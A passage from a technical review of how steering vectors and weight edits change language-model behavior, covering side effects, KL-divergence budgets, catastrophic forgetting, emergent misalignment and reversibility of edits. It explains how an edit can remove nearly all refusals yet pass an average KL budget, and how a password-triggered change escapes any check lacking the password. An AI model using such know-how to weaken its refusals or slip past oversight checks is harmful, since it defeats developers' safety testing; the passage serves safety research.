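Steer2Edit had the best combination of safety and accuracy but still lowered accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. On the 70-billion-parameter version of the model, refusals rose from 66.6% to 97.0% and accuracy fell from 51.8% to 35.7%.

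The method also raised the smaller model's refusal rate on borderline but safe prompts from 60.1% to 66.4%. An ordinary steering vector raised it further, to 76.0%, at a strength that blocked 80.1% of jailbreaks.

These results don't show that weights are a better place to intervene. Sun and colleagues say that each method chooses its own components, so the comparison with ITI and AUSteer doesn't isolate the form of the edit. Other weight edits did poorly. AlphaEdit, which changed one layer, had almost no effect. Full fine-tuning on refusal examples from the same dataset raised refusals but often sharply reduced accuracy, and a rank-1 LoRA edit did very little.

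### Subtracting two opposed fine-tunes

In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger (2025) apply the idea behind mean-difference vectors to weights. Their method, contrastive weight steering, fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behavior and another to show its opposite. It then subtracts one weight change from the other and adds a multiple of the difference to the original weights.

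Subtracting one fine-tune's weight changes from the other's is meant to cancel what the two have in common. Suppose both datasets contain short answers to political questions, but one dataset's answers flatter the user and the other's contradict them. If the weight changes are $s + b$ and $s - b$, where $s$ makes answers shorter and $b$ makes them more sycophantic, subtracting the second from the first leaves $2b$. Real training isn't perfectly additive, so some of $s$ may remain.

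Fierro and Roger used weight steering to reduce sycophancy and to induce misalignment. They found that it often generalized further than activation steering, with stronger control on new kinds of input before general capabilities declined. When fine-tuning for a particular task had made models more sycophantic or less likely to refuse harmful requests, weight steering partly reversed these changes while preserving the gains on the task.

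These are some of the most safety-relevant results for weight edits. However, testing general capabilities is a limited check for side effects, because a model can keep its math accuracy while its refusals weaken. Even a clear advantage over an averaged steering vector wouldn't show that weights are the better site, because contrastive weight steering also differs from an averaged vector in using gradient training and producing an edit that depends on the input. On Gemma, Xu and colleagues got a power-seeking score of 2.95 from an averaged vector and 3.62 from a trained one, so training can make a large difference without changing the site.

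### What the site itself contributes

If a weight edit and an activation edit give the same output for every input, they have the same side effects and generalize in the same way. The choice between them then affects only practical matters, such as who can make the edit and what software it needs. When two edits behave differently, the cause may be the objective, the data, or whether the edit depends on the input, any of which can also differ between two weight edits or two activation edits.

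On Gemma, changing the objective moved the power-seeking scores several times as far as changing the type of edit did. This is the clearest evidence that the objective matters more.

**Data.** When Kwon and colleagues changed only the reference text, math accuracy after the same edits rose from 10.9% to 79.9%. Sun and colleagues had a different AI model label the answers they used to build a truthfulness vector for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The edited model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 53.1% to 50.6%, while its accuracy on other tasks rose from 62.7% to 66.3%.

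**Input dependence.** Sun and colleagues also replaced $\hat k_i$ with the component's average input. The edit's effect then depends on how closely an input resembles that average, so it behaves more like a constant steering vector, though it still changes the weights of the same components.

| Model and target | Target score, Steer2Edit | Target score, average input | Accuracy, Steer2Edit | Accuracy, average input |
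|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, refusing jailbreaks | 88.2% | 87.9% | 28.0% | 21.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, refusing jailbreaks | 73.2% | 77.5% | 40.2% | 34.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT, truthfulness | 57.0% | 55.8% | 44.4% | 44.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, truthfulness | 53.1% | 50.4% | 62.7% | 25.3% |

Choosing which inputs trigger the edit preserved more accuracy on three of the four models, by a wide margin on one. Its effect on the target behavior was small and went in both directions. This may explain why the three types of edit had such similar power-seeking scores, since those scores measured how much of the target behavior appeared, and the benefit of input dependence may be mostly that the edit changes less of the model's other behavior.

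Two edits with similar scores may also work differently inside the model. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether steering recreates the activations a model produces when it does a task naturally. Swapping in the natural activation at one layer had less than 2% of the effect of swapping it in at all remaining layers. Steering vectors worked only when they were much longer than the natural change, 77 times as long in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. At those lengths, they produced 54% and 82% of the full effect, respectively. A model steered into such unnatural activations could match a fine-tuned model on the test questions and still behave differently on others.

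## Which measure of change predicts side effects

Developers can't test every behavior that an edit might alter, so they need a measure of the edit's size that predicts side effects they didn't test for. The argument from arbitrary coordinates rules out some measures, but which edit is smallest still depends on which of the remaining measures they use. Most of the experiments that can help them choose come from research on catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task makes a model worse at things it could already do.

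### Three kinds of locality

Side effects can appear in other tokens, other prompts or other behaviors, so an edit can be local in three senses. It is local across tokens if, at one position in one text, only the intended tokens gain or lose probability. Park et al. and *FishBack* measured locality across tokens. An edit is local across prompts if the model's output stays the same on prompts the edit wasn't meant for. It is local across behaviors if changing one behavior, such as sycophancy, leaves others, such as refusing harmful requests, unchanged.

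Suppose an edit moves probability from "Sorry" to "Sure" at the start of every reply and changes no other token's probability. The edit is local across tokens, and nearly local across prompts because ordinary replies almost never start with "Sorry". But it removes most refusals, so it isn't local across behaviors. An edit that makes the model answer one prompt with random words changes the probability of nearly every token for that prompt, but affects no other prompt.

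KL divergence combines changes across tokens and averages them over prompts, but it doesn't show which behaviors changed. An average of 0.1 nats could come from slightly different wording on every prompt or from lost refusals on a small share of prompts.

### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measure of change that predicts forgetting. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards correct answers among those the model produces itself. They used each method to train Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on math problems, chemistry questions and software tool use, and to train a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, covering skills such as common-sense reasoning, instruction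 following and programming, and tested the robot on opening and closing drawers.

A model that barely learns the new task also tends to forget little. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the methods at equal performance on the new task. RL left earlier abilities nearly unchanged, even without a KL penalty. SFT caused substantial forgetting, especially after training on math.

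To find out why, the researchers needed many more training runs than are practical with large models, so they built a toy version. A three-layer network takes an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The researchers first trained the network on this task and on recognizing items of clothing. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. Because many different output distributions are perfectly accurate on the digit task, two networks can do equally well on it and still differ in how far they have moved from the original network.

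They did this about 500 times per training method, counting checkpoints saved partway through training. They then fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each measure of change. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
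| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted length | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Activation change, Euclidean length | 0.55 |
| Activation change, sum of absolute values | 0.52 |

The two directions of KL differ little in how well they predict forgetting, compared with the gap between KL and any measure of weights or activations. But measuring change at the output is not enough by itself, because Euclidean distance between the output probabilities predicted forgetting no better than the best measures of weight change.

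The result for Fisher-weighted length is the most surprising, because for small changes this length should approximate KL on the old task. Shenfeld and colleagues even computed the Fisher matrix on the old task's inputs, but measured the output distances only on the new task's inputs. A likely reason is that the changes were too large for this approximation to hold. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated how far weights can move before such a quadratic approximation becomes unreliable, and found that RL training passed that point within about 120 steps.

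The number of weights changed was also a misleading measure. Earlier work had suggested that RL forgets less because it changes fewer weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found that most of this sparsity came from a low-precision number format, which rounds very small updates to zero. With a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

The whole table comes from the toy task. On language models, the quadratic fit for forward KL had an $R^2$ of 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference from the toy task to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy. The ranking of the other measures may not carry over from the toy task's three-layer network to language models. In a separate test on language models, they compared which Wikipedia passages had activations similar to each other's before and after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, RL scored 0.94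 and SFT 0.56, so some comparisons of activations do distinguish RL from SFT.

### The oracle test

A correlation doesn't show that a larger KL divergence causes more forgetting, since longer or more aggressive training could increase both. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore changed the divergence directly by constructing "oracle" training labels that give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible divergence from the original network.

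Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the original network gives each even digit a probability of 0.16 and each odd digit 0.04. The oracle drops the odd digits and keeps the proportions among the even ones, so each even digit gets 0.2. One of the ordinary SFT datasets labeled every even digit "0". Both targets are perfectly accurate, but the reverse KL from the original network is 0.22 nats for the oracle and 1.83 for the arbitrary label.

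SFT on the oracle labels caused less forgetting than RL did. In another test, SFT on answers from an RL-trained network caused about as little forgetting as RL. These results are stronger evidence than the correlation because they show that the output distribution a model learns matters more than the training method.

The oracle test doesn't favor one direction of KL over the other. The paper defines the oracle by forward KL, which is infinite for any perfectly accurate network if the original model gives wrong answers some probability. If we instead require accuracy just below 100%, minimizing either direction gives the same labels. The paper's theorem about why RL stays close to the original model concerns reverse KL and relies on a condition that neural networks don't generally meet.

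### Results that don't fit

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that RL forgets less than SFT, but the link with KL was weaker. The correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. The experiments compared RL with two kinds of SFT, one on correct answers from the original model (self-SFT) and one on answers from a larger model. The following figures are for the two smallest models, and forgetting is the average loss of accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points.

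| Model and training task | Self-SFT: KL, forgetting | SFT: KL, forgetting | RL: KL, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instruction following | 52.4, 6.9 | 61.1, 26.2 | 2.6, 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 39.3, 34.6 | 48.4, 28.9 | 4.1, 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 796.7, 25.3 | 1,254.7, 24.2 | 70.6, −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instruction following | 25.0, 3.0 | 47.8, 6.2 | 1.5, 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0, 14.0 | 9.2, 11.9 | 0.4, 0.5 |
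| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 896.1, 19.5 | 846.6, 29.5 | 34.9, 0.9 |

RL had the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every row. But in four of the six rows, the kind of SFT with the larger KL caused less forgetting. KL therefore predicted the large difference between RL and SFT, but not the smaller one between the two kinds of SFT. The overall correlation probably understates how useful KL is within a single task, because it pools tasks with very different KL values. The other tasks included two safety datasets, but these figures average their results with those for general abilities.

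*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) trained models on documents containing new knowledge and correlated the KL per token on those documents with the loss of two other skills.

| Model | Training documents | Instruction following | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Synthetic news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
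| Qwen 2.5 7B | Synthetic news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

The negative correlations mean that models with a larger KL tended to forget less. But each correlation is based on only six data points, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5% level. Training on the biomedical documents also caused less forgetting overall, which left less for any measure to predict.

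In the same study, Padmanabhan and colleagues found a better predictor than distance. In each model, the skills that declined most were the ones that had improved most during post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. Across seven tasks, the correlation between this improvement and the later decline was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. Developers usually also train models to refuse harmful requests at this stage, so refusals may be similarly fragile, but the researchers didn't test them.

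*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterexample to the idea that a larger KL means more forgetting. The RL-trained model had a larger KL than the SFT model but kept more of its earlier abilities. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads that the original model used for the new task, compared with 52% for SFT. The result comes from one 3-billion-parameter model, and the RL run started from the SFT model, so it isn't a clean comparison of the two methods.

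### Which prompts to measure on

KL is convenient to measure on the new task's prompts because the developer already has them. But the edit is supposed to change the model on those prompts, and side effects occur on others. KL on the new task's prompts can therefore predict forgetting only if it correlates with how much the model changes on other prompts.

Kumar and colleagues used RL to train vision-language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on navigation, medical questions or puzzles, then tested them on ten other benchmarks. Average performance stayed roughly flat because some scores rose while others fell sharply. The largest drop on any one benchmark was 67% with plain RL, 36% with a KL penalty on the training prompts, and 94% with a penalty on Fisher-weighted weight changes.

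Content-free anchoring, the method the paper proposes, penalizes changes in the model's output on sequences of random tokens. With this method, the largest drop on any benchmark was 9.1% across three model sizes and three training tasks. These random prompts also did better than a curated set of real images and questions when the set was large enough. On six further benchmarks, the worst drop was 7.4% with random prompts and 29.9% with curated ones. The curated set included examples of reading text in images and protected that ability, but it had no examples of understanding diagrams and did not protect the model's performance on them.

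A penalty on anchor prompts protects another ability only if the weight changes that would damage that ability also change the model's output on the anchors. Weight changes in many directions slightly alter the output on random sequences, while the output on a curated set changes strongly in some directions and not at all in others. Kumar and colleagues also prove that random prompts can't prevent interference with abilities close to the new task, and protecting those abilities requires relevant examples.

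*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the largest losses on tasks moderately similar to the training task. The researchers trained a model on math by having it imitate a copy of itself that had seen extra information. Accuracy on competition problems rose from 32.7% to 56.4%, but accuracy fell from 62.9% to 58.7% on difficult science questions and from 81.6% to 74.5% on logic puzzles. A developer who can use only a few test sets should therefore include moderately similar tasks as well as unrelated ones.

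The anchor study also complicates the case for KL. Kumar and colleagues penalize the squared distance between the average token embeddings before and after training. In models that use the same vectors for embedding and unembedding tokens, this is squared Euclidean length in mean coordinates. In a comparison on one navigation model, this penalty preserved other abilities better than KL did on the same curated prompts, and mostly did so on random ones. Kumar and colleagues argue that KL treats all tokens as unrelated and so penalizes a harmless paraphrase as heavily as a real error. Their distance depends on the coordinates of the embeddings, so it fails the invariance test that KL passes, but it was still more useful in this comparison.

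None of these benchmarks tests safety. Kumar and colleagues also point out that keeping a model close to its original behavior doesn't make it safe if that behavior was unsafe.

### When the smaller edit is the broader one

Emergent misalignment is the clearest safety-relevant failure of locality across behaviors. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models they had fine-tuned to write code with hidden vulnerabilities also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced the effect with a very restricted weight change, using rank-1 LoRA edits to nine layers of a 14-billion-parameter model (*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*).

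*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn only the narrow harmful behavior they are trained on, but that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution. According to Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, that paper says this is partly because general misalignment requires a weight change with a smaller norm. A developer who chose the smallest weight edit that fits the harmful data would therefore tend to get general misalignment.

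For example, suppose a layer's input has two entries. The first is 3 for every prompt, and the second is 1 for medical prompts and 0 for all others. We want to add a row of weights that raises a "bad advice" score by 1 on medical prompts.

| Edit | Weights added | Length | Effect on medical prompts | Effect on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Narrow | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

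The shortest edit relies mostly on the entry that all prompts share, because that entry is large enough that a small weight on it has a large effect. The narrow edit has to rely on the smaller entry that identifies medical prompts, so it is about three times as long.

Measuring KL on medical prompts wouldn't distinguish the two edits, since both have the same effect there, but measuring it on other prompts would favor the narrow edit. The preference for the broad edit also depends on the coordinates. If we divide the first entry by 10 and multiply its existing weights by 10, the model behaves as before, but the shortest edit now has an effect of only 0.08 on other prompts.

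*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update on the same work, describes the corresponding experiment. Models trained on bad medical advice, with a KL penalty on prompts from other domains, learned to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned on general questions. This worked for both steering vectors and LoRA edits, so the choice of prompts for the penalty could make either kind of edit narrow.

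Adjusting ordinary training settings may not reduce side effects without making the model fit its training data less well. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one dataset, and none gave better general alignment while matching or lowering the training loss.

### Penalties on outputs and activations

Kaczér and colleagues tested five defenses that a company could add when customers fine-tune its models. One penalizes KL divergence from the original model's outputs, and another penalizes Euclidean distance between the two models' activations. Preventive steering adds an "evil" steering vector during training, so that the weights don't need to change in that direction to fit the data. Inoculation prompting does something similar with an instruction to be evil. Interleaving mixes ordinary examples into the training data. None of the five penalizes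 weight changes, so the study doesn't compare weight measures with output and activation measures.

The researchers checked whether each defense prevented general misalignment, kept the model's answers coherent, and let it learn both harmless tasks and the narrow harmful task. They included the narrow task to see whether a defense blocks only the spread of misalignment or also learning in general. Their summary of the results leaves out the activation penalty.

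| Defense | Prevents general misalignment | Learns harmless tasks | Learns the narrow task | Stays coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Preventive steering | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Interleaving, random examples | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interleaving, selected examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

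The KL penalty prevented the narrow behavior here, but not in the medical advice experiment. The choice of prompts most likely explains the difference. Kaczér and colleagues computed KL on the fine-tuning data itself, where any learning increases it. The penalty also impaired learning on a harmless arithmetic task that required the model to behave very differently from before.

The best method chose its extra examples by measuring how much worse several deliberately misaligned models predicted each candidate answer than the aligned model did. If the answers came from the aligned model, the average gap in log-probability would be the forward KL from the aligned model to a misaligned one. The method therefore roughly selects the prompts on which general misalignment would be easiest to detect. A developer could choose prompts for a KL budget the same way. This requires an example of the unwanted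 side effect, though, so it wouldn't help with one that nobody has thought of.

Measurements of emergent misalignment are unreliable. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traced much of the disagreement among studies of interleaving to the standard test, whose results change substantially when the test prompts are longer. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment also depends heavily on superficial properties of the training data, such as response length.

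### Side effects at different sites

Si and colleagues compared the side effects of intervening at different sites, using methods that need no gradient-based training. They applied eight methods to four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and tested safety, truthfulness, bias, general usefulness and robustness, including whether models refused harmless requests. They grouped edits to activations and weights as "internal" methods.

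| Where the method acts | Main benefit | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Less unsafe behavior | Can worsen truthfulness and bias, and cause more refusals of harmless requests |
| Activations or weights | More truthful, less biased | Often less useful |
| Output | Modest gains in safety and truthfulness | Usually minimal |

The last row is only weak evidence for editing logits, because the methods also had less effect on their targets, and a weaker edit usually has fewer side effects at any site. A fair comparison would adjust each method to have the same effect on the target, as Park and colleagues did for steering methods and Shenfeld and colleagues for SFT and RL. The output category also includes methods that have the model rewrite its draft, which aren't logit edits.

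Of the 27 earlier papers that Si and colleagues surveyed, 22 aimed to reduce unsafe outputs or jailbreaks, and few examined what else had changed, which makes side effects easy to miss.

### What a KL budget can't detect

A developer can set a KL budget, an upper limit on the average divergence over a set of prompts, such as the 0.1 nats used in *SteeringSafety*.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a harmful request and an edit reduces the refusal rate on such requests from 99% to 1%. For simplicity, let one token stand for refusing and another for complying. Forward KL on these prompts is about 4.5 nats, but because they are so rare, they add only 0.0045 nats to the overall average. That is less than a twentieth of the budget, so the edit would pass despite removing almost all refusals.

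Sampling makes this worse. If the developer measures KL on 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, there is a 37% chance that none of them is a harmful request, in which case harmful requests contribute zero to the measured KL. Their contribution is always zero if the set contains only ordinary instructions.

A separate limit for harmful requests would catch this edit, because 4.5 nats is 45 times the budget. Kumar and colleagues similarly recommend reporting the average over the few worst benchmark results as well as the average over all of them. But a developer can set a separate limit only for a kind of prompt they know about. If an edit changes the model's behavior only when a prompt contains a particular password, KL in either direction is zero on any set of prompts without that password, however large the set.

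## Whether an edit can be undone

No measure of an edit's size detects every side effect in advance, so developers will sometimes discover harm only after they have deployed an edit. Undoing the edit can then mean three things. They can switch it off, so that the model handles the next request as it did before the edit. They can invert it by calculating the unedited activations, probabilities or weights from the edited ones. Or they can restore the earlier behavior after making other changes on top of the edit, ideally without losing those changes.

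An edit may be reversible in one sense but not another. Restoring a backup of the weights switches an edit off even if no formula could invert it, but it also discards every change the developer has made since.

### Switching an edit off

Once the operator removes the code that applies a steering vector or logit edit, new requests run on the original model, but text the model has already written stays in the context. In the earlier example, the model corrects a mistaken user 50% of the time after opening with "Well" but only 1% of the time after "Yes". Suppose a faulty edit makes it open with "Yes" 90% of the time, and the operator switches the edit off after the first word. The model then corrects the user in 5.9% of replies, compared with 25.5% if the edit had never run.

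An edit before the last layer also affects the stored keys and values that the model uses for later tokens. An operator who switches the edit off mid-reply has to recompute those keys and values.

A LoRA edit is just as easy to remove if the developer keeps it as separate matrices. If they have merged it into the weights, they can subtract it, but rounding may prevent them from recovering the original weights exactly. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits, a weight of 0.01 plus an edit of 1 becomes 1.008, and subtracting 1 leaves 0.008. Keeping a copy of the original weights avoids this error.

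*Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) gives each edit its own key so that edits can be removed individually. In the examples it reports, deleting one key restored the model's original answer to the edited question and left the other edits working.

*On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (Konduru, 2026) argues that direct changes to shared weights are structurally irreversible. In the experiments, removing an adapter restored the original model to within numerical precision, while models with directly changed weights still differed from the original after a reset. The adapter result follows from the design, because adapters leave the base weights unchanged. The result for direct changes applies only if nobody kept the original weights, so it is a stronger reason to keep backups than to avoid editing weights.

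Konduru also proposes a score for partial recovery, the recoverability factor:

$$\mathrm{RF} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{recovered})}{\mathrm{KL}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{edited})}$$

The recoverability factor can be high even when a sizable part of the change remains. Suppose an edit lowers a model's rate of agreeing with mistaken users from 50% to 10%, and an attempt to undo it brings the rate back to 40%. A quarter of the change remains, but the recoverability factor is 0.96, because KL grows roughly with the square of a small change.

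### Adding, projecting and setting

Adding a vector is invertible. If steering adds (2, 0) to the activation (3, 1), the result is (5, 1), and subtracting (2, 0) gives (3, 1) again. Projecting out a direction is not invertible, because different activations can produce the same result. For example, setting the first entry to zero turns both (3, 1) and (−2, 1) into (0, 1).

The same loss occurs in the weights. In the formality example, removing the first output direction changed the layer's top row from (1, 2) to (0, 0). The edited matrix would have been the same if that row had been (5, −3). But a developer who saves the row before the edit can restore it exactly. In Llama-3-8B, the saved row is 14,336 numbers for each MLP down-projection, a tiny fraction of its weights.

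A partial projection can be inverted because it only shrinks the component along a direction. If the edit removes 90% of the component, multiplying what is left by 10 restores it, but also multiplies any rounding error by 10. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, used partial projections to suppress refusals in two of their five models, with a different strength at each layer. Inverting such an edit requires knowing the direction and every layer's strength.

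Edits that set a quantity to a fixed value lose information in the same way as a full projection. COAST gives every edited activation the same cosine similarity with the steering direction, so the original similarity is lost. Activation capping loses the original value only for activations above the cap.

An exponential tilt at the logits can be undone by anyone who has the edited probabilities and knows the scores $s$. They multiply each probability by $e^{-s}$ and renormalize. Banning a token by setting its probability to zero cannot be undone, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

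### Steps in different coordinates

Steps along fixed directions in the same coordinates are additions, so they can be applied in any order and undone by subtracting them. Mixing coordinate systems breaks both properties. In the three-token example, a Euclidean step of 0.896 on the activation's first entry makes "father" and "mother" equally likely, and so does a step of 0.5 on the first entry of the mean coordinates. The table starts from the original probabilities each time.

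| Steps, in order | "father" | "mother" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Euclidean +0.896, Euclidean −0.896 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Mean +0.5, mean −0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Euclidean +0.896, mean −0.5 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Mean +0.5, Euclidean −0.896 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Euclidean −0.896, mean +0.5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

In the fourth row, the undo fails because the Euclidean step raised "friend" to 0.38, and a step back in mean coordinates along the first entry can't change "friend". The last two rows use the same two steps in opposite orders, and their final probabilities of "mother" differ by a factor of about 2.5. The steps in the fourth row can't be swapped, because taking the mean-coordinate step first would give "mother" a probability of −0.15.

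### The return trip under KL

Undoing an edit starts from the edited model, so the two distributions in the forward KL swap places. In the three-token example, the forward KL is 0.198 nats for making the dual edit and 0.250 nats for undoing it, while the Euclidean length is 0.964 in both directions. With a limit of 0.2 nats per change, a developer could make this edit in a single step but could not undo it in one.

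The gap is much larger for strong edits. Suppose an edit lowers the rate of a behavior from 50% to one in a million. The edit has a forward KL of 6.2 nats, but reversing it has a forward KL of only 0.69 nats. KL-regularized reinforcement learning averages over the new model instead, so its penalty for restoring the behavior in later training would be 6.2 nats, whereas a forward-KL budget of 0.7 nats would permit it. Neither figure matters if the developer can switch the edit off.

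### Retracing dual steering

An exact step in mean coordinates can be undone as long as it stays inside the convex hull of the unembedding vectors. In the three-token example, a step of 1.2 on the first entry would lower the probability of "father" to zero and put the result on the hull's boundary, which no finite activation can reach.

Inversion becomes unreliable near the boundary. If the probability of "father" is 0.0001, an error of 0.0001 can double it, which shifts its logit by 0.69. If the probability is 0.3, the same error shifts the logit by 0.0003. Park and colleagues keep steering until the target concept has a relative probability of 0.9999, so their edits often end where inversion is unreliable.

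Their algorithm adds another source of error. Reversing the probe's sign doesn't retrace a step, because the covariance that determines the step's direction is different at the new activation. With their regularizer of 0.005, a single step of length 0.5 toward "mother" changes the three probabilities from 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30 to 0.51, 0.19 and 0.29. An equal step back changes them to 0.63, 0.10 and 0.28.

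Smaller steps reduce this error, and infinitely small ones would retrace the path exactly, even with regularization. But the regularized path curves in mean coordinates, so subtracting a multiple of the probe in those coordinates wouldn't reverse the edit. A developer who needs the original activation should store it, which takes a few thousand numbers per token.

Park and colleagues didn't test undoing an edit, and no published experiment appears to compare Euclidean and mean-coordinate edits on reversibility. The three-token results come from arithmetic and don't show how large the errors would be in a real model.

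### Undoing one edit after making another

Suppose a developer makes edit $A$, then edit $B$, and later wants to remove only $A$. If $A$ is invertible, they can apply its inverse, but this leaves exactly the effect of $B$ alone only if the two edits commute:

$$A^{-1}BA = B \quad\text{exactly when}\quad AB = BA.$$

Two fixed weight differences can be added in either order with the same result, but the order of training and an edit usually matters, because each training update depends on the model's current behavior. For example, a model might output a single number, initially 1. A steering vector adds 2, and training with the vector in place then adjusts the weights until the output is 4. Removing the vector leaves an output of 2, whereas the original output was 1 and training without the vector would have produced 4.

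Preventive steering relies on the fact that removing an edit after further training doesn't return the model to its earlier state. In the version that *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tests as a baseline, the developer trains the model with the vector for the unwanted trait added, then removes the vector before deployment.

Edits that set a feature to a value can also fail to commute. Such an edit reads the feature with a probe $r$ and moves the activation along a displacement $w$ until the reading equals the target. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) prove in *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference* that two of these edits commute for all activations and targets only if neither edit's displacement changes the other's reading.

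Suppose one edit sets the first entry of an activation to 1 by moving along (1, 0), and another sets the second entry to 1 by moving along (0.5, 1). Starting from (0, 0), the first edit followed by the second gives (1.5, 1), which overshoots the developer's target for the first entry by 0.5. The opposite order gives (1, 1), which meets both targets.

Ahnouch and Elaachak also propose applying pairs of edits in both orders and comparing the observed difference with the one their formula predicts. In simulations with nonlinear effects, this discrepancy had a median rank correlation of 0.96 with the errors from combining three edits, compared with 0.27 for a score based only on how much the probes and displacements overlap. They didn't run this test on a real language model.

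Experiments on real models confirm that the order of interventions can matter. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) tested 417 combinations of knowledge editing, compression and unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge. The table compares the success of factual edits to Llama-3-8B, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they were made before and after unlearning of hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity.

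| Unlearning method | Edits by fine-tuning | Edits by MEMIT | Edits by LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.07 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| RMU | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

When unlearning by gradient difference was combined with editing by fine-tuning, edit success was 0.99 in one order and 0.32 in the other. With RMU, which disrupts the model's activations on text about the hazardous subject, the order made almost no difference. All these methods change weights, so the choice of unlearning objective had a large effect even though the site of intervention stayed the same. Order had less effect on accuracy for the hazardous knowledge, changing it by at most 0.07 in eight of the nine combinations and by 0.24 in the ninth.

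General benchmarks can miss these interactions. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues combined MEMIT with the pruning method Wanda, the order in which they applied the two changed edit success by 0.24 but had almost no effect on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

### Negating a task vector

A task vector is the weight change from fine-tuning a model on a task. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned model restores the original. Negation instead subtracts it from the original model, which is meant to make that model less likely to do what the fine-tuning taught.

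*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and perplexity on ordinary text stayed within 0.5 points of the original model's. Subtracting a random vector had little effect, so the reduction depended on the vector's direction. Training directly against the toxic comments also reduced toxicity but badly damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text.

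Subtracting a fine-tuning weight change may not have the opposite effect of adding it. In the one-unit ReLU network with both weights at 1, raising each weight by 0.5 increases positive outputs by 125%, while lowering each by 0.5 reduces them by only 75%.

Later results for a larger model were less favorable. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that plain negation didn't reduce toxicity effectively in LLaMA-2-7B without harming other abilities. It attributes this to a component that the toxic vector shares with vectors for unrelated tasks. The researchers estimated that component from seven other fine-tuned models and removed it from the toxic vector before negating that vector, which reduced toxicity while preserving accuracy on control tasks. Contrastive weight steering is meant to avoid the same problem.

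### Undoing weight edits without a backup

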